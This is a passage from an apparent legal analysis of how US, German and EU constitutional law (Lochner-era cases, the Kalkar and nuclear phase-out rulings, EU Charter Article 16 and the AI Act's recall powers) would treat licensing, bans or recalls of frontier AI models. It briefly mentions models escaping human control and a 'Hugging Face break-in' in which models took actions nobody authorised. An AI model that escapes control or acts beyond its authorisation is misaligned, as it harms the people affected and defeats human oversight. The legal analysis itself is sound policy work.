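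Some scholars think the Court was wrong to stop protecting economic liberty so completely. In *Rehabilitating Lochner* (2011), the legal scholar David Bernstein argues that the justices of 1905 were applying an old American suspicion of laws that favour one group at another's expense. In his account, the hours limit suited large unionised bakeries and hurt small ones, many of them run by recent immigrants. Siegan argues in an earlier article, also titled *Rehabilitating Lochner*, that liberty of contract was part of the Fourteenth Amendment's original purpose. The Congress that wrote the amendment had passed the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which protected the right to make contracts and own property.

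Teaching American History's *Lochner v. New York* notes that libertarians also point to *Buchanan v Warley* (1917), where the Court struck down a Louisville ordinance that kept Black buyers off mostly white blocks and white buyers off mostly Black ones. This history is a fairly good case for protecting people from laws that shut them out of a trade or a neighbourhood. It is a much weaker case for allowing unlicensed training runs, because the courts that protected liberty of contract also let states regulate dangerous work.

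Randy Barnett, who wants judges to presume in favour of liberty, objects mainly to *Lee Optical*. In *Carolene Products* the Court had let challengers use evidence to rebut the presumption that a law is constitutional, and he argues that *Lee Optical* made this almost impossible. If judges followed Barnett, California would have to defend its licensing law with facts. It could show a risk of cyberattacks fairly easily, using the developers' own incident reports, but a risk of extinction would be much harder to show.

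#### Caskets and eyebrows

The revivalists have won some cases in lower courts. The Benedictine monks of Saint Joseph Abbey in Louisiana began making plain wooden caskets after Hurricane Katrina damaged the timber they had been selling. State law let only licensed funeral directors sell caskets. To comply, the monks would have needed a funeral parlour with room for thirty people, an embalming room and a full-time funeral director. Yet Louisiana set no standards for caskets and didn't require anyone to be buried in one.

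In *St. Joseph Abbey v Castille* (2013), the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas struck down the restriction on casket sales. It held that protecting an industry from competition is not a legitimate purpose in itself, and that judges need not accept "nonsensical explanations" for a law. Another federal appeals court had upheld a similar law in Oklahoma in 2004, reasoning that states often favour particular industries and are allowed to. The Supreme Court hasn't resolved the disagreement.

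*Patel v Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation* (2015) concerned eyebrow threading, which is removing hair with a loop of cotton thread. Texas required 750 hours of training for a licence and conceded that about 320 were unrelated to threading. The Texas Supreme Court held that the requirement was oppressive and violated the state's constitution. It also held that judges may consider a law's actual effects, so an AI developer in Texas could offer evidence that a federal judge would probably ignore.

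A sensible licensing law aimed at catastrophic AI risk would probably survive under *St. Joseph Abbey*, because it would have a purpose that Louisiana's casket law lacked. Nobody could say what harm a casket from an unlicensed seller might do, but AI developers' own researchers have described how an uncontrolled model might harm people who never dealt with the company.

A licensing law can have a good purpose and still protect established companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful models, and critics suspected him of wanting to keep out competitors. A $1 million fee means little to a company that spends billions, but it might stop a university from training a model. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations reduces this worry, because anyone who can afford a training run that large can afford the fee.

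Particular clauses would be easier to challenge in court than the licence as a whole. Funeral professionals held eight of the nine seats on the Louisiana board that enforced the casket law. A frontier AI licensing board run by existing developers would deserve the same suspicion, as would a rule that only companies with an approved model could apply to train another. Judges could strike down clauses like these without accepting that anyone has a right to build dangerous systems.

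### Notice and a hearing

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025), the most direct study of how these doctrines apply to AI, finds that substantive due process and equal protection pose "minimal obstacles" to licensing models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff supervised the work, calls it a starting point rather than the final word. The full version, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025), argues that people may have an interest in technological innovation but no fundamental right to it.

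They expect more trouble from procedural due process, which requires the government to act fairly when it takes away something a person is legally entitled to, usually by providing notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. A court decides how much procedure is due by weighing the person's interest, the chance that existing procedures will produce a mistake that better ones would prevent, and the government's interest, including the cost of more procedure.

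A developer must already have an entitlement before it can claim to have been deprived of one. In *Board of Regents v Roth* (1972), a university didn't renew a lecturer's one-year contract, and the Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because his entitlement had ended with the contract. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has a protected interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, though money already spent preparing a training run might support a claim. They advise legislators to specify when an entitlement begins and to make licences expire unless renewed. A company whose licence has expired would have a weaker claim than one whose licence a regulator revokes.

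The government must usually hold a hearing before it revokes a licence. *Bell v Burson* (1971) concerned a Georgia law that suspended the licences of uninsured drivers involved in accidents unless they put up money for possible damages. The Supreme Court held that the state had to consider whether a driver might be liable before suspending the licence.

An emergency can justify government action before any hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v Chicago* (1908), the Court let city officials seize and destroy rotten poultry and leave the owner to sue afterwards. Peckham wrote the opinion, as he had in *Lochner*. A regulator who believed that a model was about to escape could rely on this case. Its argument would be stronger if it only switched the model off, because a model, unlike destroyed poultry, can go back into use if the regulator turns out to be wrong.

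Two rulings about Anthropic in 2026 show how much these procedural questions can matter. After the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, the government labelled it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work. In August a federal judge in California held that officials had illegally punished the company for its speech and had denied it due process by giving it no notice or chance to reply. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. At a hearing, Anthropic could have explained that it can't reach models already running on the Pentagon's systems, and its evidence for this was undisputed.

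On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse some military tasks. The court found no constitutional violation, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Neither case tested a law on building AI. Even the California judge left Anthropic's property claim undecided, relying instead on the harm to the company's reputation and its loss of eligibility for government work.

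### Why developers plead speech and takings

Because economic liberty gets so little protection, a company's lawyers look for a better-protected right. The First Amendment expressly protects freedom of speech and the Fifth requires payment for takings, so xAI relied on both in challenging California's disclosure law. A speech claim is especially useful because it can lead a court to apply strict scrutiny.

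AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that xAI relied only on the First Amendment when it challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. The company could also have objected to the burden on its business, since the law imposes penalties of $500,000 per violation, but that objection would have faced rational-basis review. On 4 September 2026 the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge didn't decide whether the ban violates free speech, and xAI appealed.

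xAI did include a due process claim when it sued Colorado in April over a law against algorithmic discrimination. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* reports that the company also relied on free speech, equal protection and limits on state interference with interstate commerce. Colorado repealed and replaced the law on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), which makes a ruling on the original version unlikely. No court appears to have struck down an AI law in 2026 for violating economic liberty.

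Speech claims fit some AI laws much better than others. A ban on certain images restricts what a model's users can express, but a requirement to get a licence before training applies before the model has produced anything. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if it covered more, they expect a licensing system to survive a challenge if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government has to justify each refusal. Those conditions would protect a developer more than rational-basis review does, but a regulator could still refuse to license a model it could show to be dangerous.

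## German pharmacies and nuclear plants

A company that challenges an AI law in Germany can rely directly on its freedom to run a business, an argument xAI mostly avoided in the United States. *Lochner Abroad*, a comparison of the two countries' constitutional law, describes their constitutions as similar in many fundamental respects. But the German one, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, expressly protects people's freedom to choose and practise an occupation (Article 12) and their property (Article 14). The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down a statute that violates either article. It has also applied them to nuclear power, a lawful industry that could kill very large numbers of people. None of these rulings concerned AI, so applying them to frontier developers would be an extension.

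### The pharmacist and the three steps

In 1956 Bavarian officials refused to let a qualified pharmacist open a pharmacy in the town of Traunreut. State law allowed a new pharmacy only where the public needed one to secure its supply of medicines. The new pharmacy also had to be financially viable and not take so much trade from neighbouring pharmacies that they could no longer operate properly. The pharmacist challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court and won. The court's *Apotheken-decision* (1958) is still the starting point for disputes about Article 12.

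Under Article 12, people may choose their occupation freely, and the law may regulate how they practise it. Read literally, this would stop legislators from restricting the choice at all. The judges rejected that reading because someone who opens a pharmacy is choosing an occupation and starting to practise it at the same time. They treated Article 12 as a single freedom that becomes harder to restrict the closer a law comes to interfering with the choice. A law falls on one of three steps:

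1. Rules on how people practise an occupation, such as opening hours. Sensible considerations of the common good are enough to justify these, as long as they aren't excessively burdensome.
2. Personal entry conditions, such as training and exams. These must protect a public interest important enough to outweigh the individual's freedom, and must be in proportion to the aim of getting the work done properly.
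3. Objective limits on entry, which applicants can do nothing to satisfy, such as a cap on the number of pharmacies. In general, only "provable or highly probable" serious dangers to an extremely important public interest can justify these.

The legislature has to use the lowest step that will work. It may move up only if it can show that measures on the lower step very probably can't control the danger.

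The judges were strictest about objective limits because these can exclude a person who has spent years training for the work. They also suspected legislators of using such limits to protect existing businesses from competition, which they thought could never justify a limit. Bavaria had argued that if there were too many pharmacies, struggling owners would handle medicines carelessly. Under *Lee Optical*, an American judge could have upheld the law because this harm was possible, but the German judges asked how likely it was and weren't convinced by Bavaria's argument.

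German courts now ask similar questions of most laws that restrict basic rights, under a test called proportionality. A restriction must be suitable for a legitimate aim and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. It must also not impose an excessive burden compared with what it achieves.

### Where AI rules would fall

A duty to test models for dangerous abilities and report incidents would be on the lowest step, because it regulates how a company trains models but doesn't keep the company out of the business. Public safety is an obvious reason for such a duty, so a developer would have to show that the tests were unreasonably burdensome.

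How German law would treat a developer licence depends on the licence's conditions. It could require qualified security staff, a plan for containing the model and enough money to carry out the plan. Any serious company can meet these conditions with effort. They are like a pharmacist's exams, and preventing mass deaths is important enough to justify them. But a rule that only companies with an approved model may train another would be an objective limit, because a newcomer could never satisfy it. A fixed number of licences would also be an objective limit. A German court would suspect both of protecting the existing developers.

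A ban on training above a threshold is harder to classify. If the occupation is developing AI, the ban only regulates how people practise it, since they can still train smaller models. If training frontier models is a separate occupation, the ban closes it to everyone, however well qualified. The Federal Constitutional Court defined occupations broadly enough to include new and unusual ones, which helps a developer argue that training frontier models is one. Nozick had the same trouble with how to describe an activity when he considered whether Russian roulette was a way of having fun. A German judge could partly avoid the problem, because protection increases gradually as a law comes closer to restricting the choice of occupation. For a company whose whole business is frontier models, a ban would come very close to restricting that choice.

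On the top step, nobody would dispute that human survival is an extremely important interest. The state would have more trouble proving that the danger is "highly probable", since Hubinger's 10 percent isn't high in the ordinary sense. It would also have to show that testing and licensing very probably couldn't control the danger. Under the pharmacy judgment alone, a ban might well fail. But the judges in that case were thinking about careless pharmacists, and twenty years later the court had to consider the much larger danger from nuclear plants.

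### The Kalkar reactor

In December 1972 officials issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia. Fast breeders produce plutonium, which can fuel other reactors or make bombs. A man who owned a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a permit only if the operator took every precaution necessary in light of existing science and technology. A higher administrative court thought this standard too vague for something as dangerous as a breeder, and asked the constitutional court whether parliament had to set more concrete rules.

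In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It held that only parliament could make the basic choice for or against nuclear power, because that choice affected so many people's freedom and living conditions. Parliament had made it by passing the Act. Nobody could yet know whether breeder reactors would be useful or harmful, and the judges thought they had no legal criteria for replacing parliament's prediction with their own. However, parliament had to watch for new dangers and reconsider its decision if circumstances changed.

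The judges also accepted that no reactor can be perfectly safe, so officials could license one without being absolutely certain that it would never have an accident. But the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the potential consequences, the lower it had to be. Every citizen had to bear the "residual risk", meaning doubts beyond the limits of practical reason that remain only because human knowledge is limited.

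People must accept only the risk that remains once the best available science has ruled out an accident for practical purposes, so a low probability isn't enough by itself. This standard supplies the lower limit that Justice Ryan's sliding scale in *Wilsonville* lacked. The German judges didn't set a number, but they would treat an allegation with no scientific support as beyond practical reason.

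Given Hubinger's forecast and METR's doubts about Anthropic's report, a frontier developer couldn't easily describe extinction as a residual risk in this sense. If Germany applied the Atomic Energy Act's standard to training runs, the developer would have to show that it had taken every precaution known to science. Researchers may not yet know of any adequate precaution for a model that might escape human control, and if they don't, officials would have to refuse the licence. This standard is close to the reverse of Montana's rule.

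According to *The Fast Breeder SNR 300*, builders finished the reactor in 1985, but North Rhine-Westphalia's governing party had turned against nuclear energy and, despite the ruling, the operators never got permission to start it. The project ended in March 1991.

### Property that entails obligations

Article 14 guarantees property but leaves its content and limits to legislation. It adds that "property entails obligations" and that its use should also serve the public good. The Basic Law thus makes something like Honoré's prohibition of harmful use part of the constitution and leaves parliament to specify what it covers.

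In its judgment on closing Germany's nuclear plants, *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court explained that parliament's limits on property must be proportionate, treat owners equally and respect their legitimate expectations. Property that secures a person's own freedom gets the most protection. Parliament has more room to regulate property with a strong "social dimension", meaning that its use matters greatly to other people. Nuclear plants are an extreme example because companies own them, the public has relied on their electricity, and they carry a risk of enormous harm.

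A frontier data centre also has a strong social dimension, for similar reasons, while a home computer has very little. Unlike Montana's Act, German law can therefore treat the two differently. That makes it easier to accept a limit on the largest training runs without worrying that officials might restrict home computers too.

The German rule on compensation is also easier for a government to satisfy than US takings law. Expropriation always requires compensation, but the court held that the state expropriates property only when it takes it from the owner and acquires it for itself or someone else. A ban on using property isn't expropriation, even if it makes the property almost worthless. Such a ban may still be disproportionate without compensation, and the nuclear companies argued that the one they faced was.

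### Closing lawful power plants

Parliament first decided to phase out nuclear power in 2002. It gave each plant an electricity allowance based on a 32-year working life, and the plant had to close once it had used the allowance up. Owners could transfer unused allowances from older plants to newer ones. Late in 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. Three months after that law was published, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. By August 2011 parliament had cancelled the extension and set a closing date for every plant. Subsidiaries of E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained to the constitutional court.

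They had a reasonable point about consistency. Parliament had decided in 2010 that the plants were safe enough to run for longer, and Fukushima had revealed nothing new about the dangers of German reactors. The Federal Constitutional Court nevertheless held that reducing the remaining risk as quickly as possible was a legitimate aim, even if only parliament's willingness to accept that risk had changed. The court found the closures suitable because they made Germany safer, even though reactors just across the border kept running. It also found them necessary.

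Most of the dispute was about whether the burden was excessive. The cancelled extension covered more than 1,804 terawatt-hours of electricity, nearly twice what the plants had left from 2002. But the companies had done nothing to earn the extension and had held it for only a few months, so parliament could take it back without paying them.

The judges held that a serious restriction must respond to dangers people can realistically recognise, so fear alone could not justify the closures. A change in public mood often doesn't justify a sudden reversal either. But with a technology like nuclear power, where an accident is very unlikely but could do immense harm, how much risk to accept is largely a political decision. Parliament could therefore react to an event that had only made people more aware of a known danger.

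The companies won on two points. The first concerned the electricity allowances Parliament had granted in 2002 to make up for ending the plants' right to run indefinitely. The companies were entitled to rely on these allowances, but the new closing dates would leave Vattenfall unable to use about 46 terawatt-hours, some 30 percent of its original allowance, and RWE between 36 and 42. Their competitors E.ON and EnBW had more than enough time to use theirs, and the judges found no good reason for the difference. Parliament had to let Vattenfall and RWE use their allowances or compensate them.

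The companies could also claim for money they had spent on their plants because of the 2010 extension. These claims covered only investments made between 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry announced a moratorium on nuclear energy.

#### The 2020 order and the 2021 settlement

The court gave parliament until June 2018 to fix both problems. Parliament passed a new law that year, but it would take effect only if the European Commission approved it or issued a binding statement that no approval was needed. The Commission's staff sent only an informal letter. In *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the law had never come into force. It added that the law would have been inadequate even if it had, because it required the companies to first try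 to sell their unused electricity to competitors without knowing which terms they had to accept. They could either take a bad offer or risk getting no compensation from the state.

The government and the companies settled in 2021. The state agreed to pay about €2.428 billion, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*, and the companies dropped all their lawsuits. The environment ministry's summary of the terms, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, divides this into €2.285 billion for lost electricity and €142.5 million for wasted investments. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion of the money for lost electricity, and RWE received the other €860 million. Germany's last three reactors shut down in April 2023.

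### What a developer could claim

If Germany banned large training runs, developers would keep their chips and the state would acquire nothing, so the ban wouldn't be an expropriation. Losing a training licence probably wouldn't entitle them to compensation either. The Federal Constitutional Court held that a licence to operate a nuclear plant isn't property, and that a company has no property right in the profits it hopes to make.

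A developer's best claim would be for money it spent relying on a promise in a statute. If parliament guaranteed ten years of unrestricted training to attract data centres and repealed the guarantee a year later, it would probably have to compensate companies for what they had invested in the meantime. A company that started building because of a minister's speech would have a much weaker claim, since the court counted only expectations formed after parliament had voted. A legislature that may later need to stop dangerous training can avoid large compensation payments by not guaranteeing that training will be allowed.

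Developers that rent their compute have less property to lose, so they would rely more on Article 12. In 2016 the judges found that Article 12 gave the nuclear companies no more protection than Article 14 did. It would be strange if a developer renting chips could defeat a ban by citing the pharmacy judgment when their owner could not. A court would probably avoid that result by accepting a lower probability of harm under both articles when the possible harm is greater.

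Foreign ownership might also affect whether a developer can sue. The Basic Law extends these rights to domestic companies. Vattenfall's German subsidiary was owned by the Swedish state, and the court allowed it to sue only as an exception, based partly on EU law. An American developer would normally need a German subsidiary to bring such a claim.

### When people dispute the danger itself

In the nuclear cases, everyone agreed that radioactivity kills but disagreed about whether engineers could contain it. With AI, people also disagree about whether the worst danger exists.

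The court has considered a danger of that kind once. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, perhaps within five years. She wanted Germany to use its influence at CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, to limit the energy of the experiments. The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to take up her complaint. Most physicists thought science had refuted her scenario, and the few who took it seriously claimed only that nobody had disproved it. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

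The judges' reasoning is much more useful to people who fear AI than the result suggests. They wrote that current science must rule out, for practical purposes, an "apocalyptic" outcome from a scientific project. Where experts discuss an understandable route to such an outcome, or can't fully exclude one, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is helping to create the risk, it must stop. Later judges may read this reasoning narrowly, because a panel of the court wrote it when rejecting a complaint.

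Warnings about AI would probably meet the Federal Constitutional Court's requirement of coherence. They come from researchers who build the systems, and in the Hugging Face break-in, models already did things that nobody had authorised. A developer could answer that the path from a break-in to extinction is still speculative. But CERN's physicists could argue that cosmic rays had caused the same kind of collisions for billions of years without harm, and an AI developer has no comparable evidence from nature.

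Even so, a citizen who sued to force a ban would probably lose. German courts find that the state has failed in its duty to protect life only if it has done nothing or its measures are plainly inadequate, and the EU's AI Act already imposes some duties on developers. The same deference would help a parliament that banned large training runs because experts disagreed about whether they were safe, since judges would be reluctant to settle the disagreement themselves.

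### A model trained across the border

Each German closure removed a source of radiation near German homes, even though there were still reactors abroad. A German ban on training an AI model might not remove any danger. If the developer moved the same training run to Texas, the finished model could reach German computers just as easily, and the developer could argue that the ban wasn't suitable for its aim.

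That argument would probably fail at first, since a measure is suitable if it might help, and some developers might cancel a training run instead of moving it abroad. It would carry more weight when judges compared the burden with the benefit. The government could cite the court's 2021 climate ruling, which held that Germany can't escape its responsibility by pointing to other countries' emissions. The comparison is imperfect, because every tonne of avoided emissions helps a little, whereas one uncontrolled model trained abroad could cause a catastrophe. A ban that took effect only once other countries had agreed to similar limits would be much easier to defend.

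In the collider case, the judges left open whether Germany must protect people from a danger created by an international organisation it belongs to. Germany has a vote on CERN's council but no vote in the decisions of a developer in California, so any duty to protect Germans from foreign models would mostly require it to negotiate with other governments and control how companies use those models in Germany.

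## Article 16 of the EU Charter and the AI Act

The European Union can decide whether a developer may sell a model trained in Texas to some 450 million people, while Germany alone can do little about such a model. The developer could object by citing Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which recognises "the freedom to conduct a business" but qualifies it with the words "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law.

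The EU's judges take the qualifying words to mean that governments may restrict business more freely than they may restrict most other things the Charter protects. The judges still apply Article 52 of the Charter to Article 16. Article 52 requires any limit on a Charter right to respect the right's essence and to be proportionate, much as German law does. Read literally, the qualifying words would give no protection against a new statute, which is the same problem as with "lawful purposes" in Montana's Act, but the judges don't read them literally.

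### How business freedom entered the Charter

In 1999 Europe's leaders set up a convention to gather existing rights into one charter without creating new ones. In *The freedom to conduct a business*, the legal scholar Hilary Hogan (2024) examines how the Charter came to include that freedom, which few constitutions mention.

The convention's first list, in January 2000, covered the freedom to choose an occupation but left out business. A draft in March added the words "or business", but they were gone by May. In July, members linked to the centre-right European People's Party proposed a separate article on free enterprise, and the first full draft included one without qualification. Jürgen Meyer, who represented the German parliament, asked why the Charter should single out entrepreneurs. On the evening of 25 September, the centre-right group resolved that the article was essential to balance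 the Charter's social rights. The next morning, the drafting committee presented a version with the qualifying words, which its vice-chair Guy Braibant said would keep the freedom from being unconditional. That text stayed in the Charter, which became binding in 2009.

The official explanations to the Charter trace Article 16 to earlier rulings, starting with *Nold* (1974). This is a generous reading of *Nold*, because the coal wholesaler who brought the case lost and the judges refused to protect mere commercial opportunities. The article looks more like a political compromise than a summary of existing law, so although it is just as binding, its drafters left judges little guidance on how strong the freedom should be.

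### Which restrictions have survived

In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster had bought exclusive Austrian rights to Europa League football. An EU directive required the broadcaster to let rivals show short extracts in their news programmes and to charge them only the extra cost of access, which was zero. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the rule and said that Article 16 allows public authorities a broad range of interventions. In *Lidl* (2016), the Court upheld a duty to put the price on each pack of fresh poultry, although the supermarket wanted to show it on the shelf instead.

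Businesses have also won cases under Article 16. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), a Belgian copyright society wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, permanently and at its own expense. The Court of Justice held that such an order would seriously infringe the provider's freedom to conduct its business. In *Alemo-Herron* (2013), a private company had taken over a London council's leisure services. Its employees' contracts tied their pay to future deals between unions and public employers, but the company could not take part in those talks. The court held that binding the company to those deals could affect the very essence of its freedom to conduct a business. Stephen Weatherill, a scholar of EU law, found this judgment so odd that he wanted it to be forgotten.

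The two businesses that won had lost control of something central to their operations, one with no end date and the other with no say over the terms. The size of the cost doesn't distinguish them from the businesses that lost. In *McDonagh* (2013), the court made Ryanair pay for the meals and hotel of a passenger stranded for a week by a volcanic eruption, despite the enormous cost to airlines of doing this for everyone. In *UPC Telekabel* (2014), the court accepted an order against another internet provider, but that order named a single website and let the provider choose how to block it.

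The purpose of a rule also matters. EU judges have nearly always upheld rules that protect consumers, but have been more sceptical of some that protect workers. A rule against dangerous models is much closer to consumer protection than to wage bargaining, so a developer challenging it would start at a disadvantage.

### A full right or a weak one

Neves (2023), in *The freedom to conduct a business as a driver for AI governance*, denies that Article 16 is "a diminished or functionalised right" and wants legislators to strike a fair balance between companies and everyone else. She thinks the AI Act's drafters took business freedom into account, though she finds some of its provisions too rigid. Hogan worries instead that an open-ended right to conduct a business could become a tool for deregulation. O'Connor (2024), in *Business Freedoms and Fundamental Rights in European Union Law*, wants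 judges to interpret Article 16 alongside social rights and the rest of EU law, not as a free-standing economic right.

The General Court of the European Union, which sits below the Court of Justice, held in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) that Article 16 lets a business freely use its economic, technical and financial resources "within the limits of its liability for its own acts". This right is the nearest thing in EU law to step 3, but like Honoré's account of ownership, it has a built-in limit. The court also held that a rule interferes with business freedom if it may impose significant costs or require difficult technical changes. Almost any serious regulation does that, so the EU must justify nearly all the serious regulation it imposes on businesses.

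The justification is easy to supply, however, because where legislators make political and economic choices or assess complex facts, the judges will strike down a law only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. Article 16 therefore gives weak protection, at least against legislation, even though it covers a lot. It is still harder for a government to satisfy than the test in *Lee Optical*, because the judges examined the EU's actual reasons and didn't invent any for it.

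### The AI Act's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, if they pose a "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the cap imagined earlier for Montana. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below this threshold if it is equally capable. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the developer of a model above the threshold can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic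 risk.

The duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, are to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission's AI Office can also run evaluations. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may then "request" that a developer reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

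When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it acknowledged that the rules would restrict the freedom to conduct a business under Article 16, along with the freedom of the arts and sciences. It argued that the restrictions served health, safety, consumer protection and other fundamental rights, and that they were proportionate and limited to the minimum necessary. But it was writing about "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models later, so the Commission's defence doesn't cover the duties that matter most to a frontier developer.

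Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, left the duties, the threshold and the recall power in place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay of many high-risk rules and a ban on some further practices among the regulation's main effects. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole oversight of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) treats this change as central.

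### Amazon's defeat and the compute threshold

No company is known to have challenged the AI Act under Article 16. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) found two cases at the Court of Justice that invoke the Act, but both concern people's right to an explanation of decisions made with AI.

Amazon's challenge to the EU's Digital Services Act is the closest guide to how such a case would go. The Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These include assessing systemic risks, paying for independent audits and giving researchers access to data. When the Commission designated Amazon's store as one of these platforms, Amazon argued that the law violated its freedom to conduct a business. It said that shops don't endanger society as social networks might, and that milder rules would have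 worked.

The General Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a very large shop can expose more people to dangerous or illegal products, and that the existence of a milder rule doesn't by itself show that legislators violated Article 16. Amazon also complained of heavy costs without estimating what changing its computer systems would cost. The judges added that protecting consumers could justify even significant losses.

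A developer challenging the AI Act's compute threshold would have a weaker case than Amazon had. Amazon suggested that the EU should have judged each platform on its qualities or used a presumption that companies could rebut, but the judges accepted that case-by-case judgements would be slower and costlier than counting users. The AI Act already contains such a rebuttable presumption. The developer could fairly object that compute is a poor measure of danger, and that objection might have defeated a flat cap in Montana. It would probably fail in the EU's courts, because a measure can be rough without being manifestly inappropriate.

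The Court of Justice may yet change this. Amazon has appealed (Tar, 2026, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*), and so has the Commission. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), the Commission argues that the judges should not have let Amazon challenge certain provisions of the law in this way. If the Commission wins, a developer might find it harder to use a dispute about one decision to challenge the duties on which that decision is based.

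### A challenge to a recall order

Suppose an American developer releases a model in October 2026 and gives customers access to it through the developer's servers. AI Office testers find that the model can repeatedly break into replicas of hospital networks and that users can easily bypass its safeguards. The Commission hears the developer's side, then orders it to recall the model from the EU market until it fixes the problem.

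The developer could ask the General Court to annul the order, but it would normally have to obey in the meantime, though it could request a suspension. In September 2023, Amazon won a suspension of its duty to publish details of its advertisements, but it lost that suspension six months later.

A recall is a more serious interference than anything Amazon faced, because Amazon could keep running its shop. A recall probably wouldn't destroy the essence of the developer's freedom to conduct a business, since the company could still sell other models in Europe, sell this one elsewhere, and bring it back once it was safer. A start-up with one model and only European customers would have a better argument that a recall destroyed the essence of its freedom.

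The developer's best argument concerns the wording of Article 93. The Commission may demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern", but it may demand a recall, which is far more drastic, whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". Greek law once let a minister block mass redundancies on grounds as broad as the interests of the national economy, and in *AGET Iraklis* (2016) the Court of Justice held that criteria this general violated the employer's freedom. Judges could uphold Article 93 by reading it to require at least as much evidence for a recall as for a milder measure. The AI Office has that evidence here, so the argument would be more useful against a recall made without an evaluation.

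The judges would next consider whether milder measures would suffice. They would probably scrutinize an order against one company more closely than a statute, though they defer to the Commission on complex technical questions. The developer might offer to block hacking requests or serve only customers whose identity it had verified. Article 93 lets the Commission make such commitments binding and close the case, so rejecting an offer that would work as well as a recall would look excessive. The developer could also object, as it could to a German training ban, that the danger would remain abroad, but a recall would at least stop people from buying access in Europe.

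The outcome would depend mostly on the evidence, and two disputes about insecticides show how much the Commission would need. In 2013 it restricted several insecticides it thought endangered bees. Bayer and Syngenta challenged the restrictions on three of them, arguing partly from property rights and business freedom, and lost in the General Court in 2018. The EU's precautionary principle lets officials act before scientists are certain, provided the risk has scientific support and isn't purely hypothetical. On the same day, BASF won its case about a fourth insecticide because the Commission hadn't assessed the consequences of restricting it.

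By that standard, a recall based on repeated break-ins during testing would probably survive if the Commission had also considered what hospitals and businesses would lose without the model. A recall based only on Hubinger's forecast probably wouldn't, because the forecast isn't about this model.

A developer that lost its case might still refuse to comply. If its worldwide turnover were €20 billion, and a fifth of that came from selling the model in the EU, the largest single fine would be €600 million, while a recall would cost it €4 billion a year in lost sales. Refusing would be cheaper unless the Commission fined it repeatedly.

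### Models that never reach the market

The European Commission can't recall a model that its developer keeps off the European market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Developers must still tell the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, according to its *General FAQ*, but the Commission can't use a recall to stop the training. A company in California could run tests like those behind the Hugging Face break-in on an unreleased model without risking a recall.

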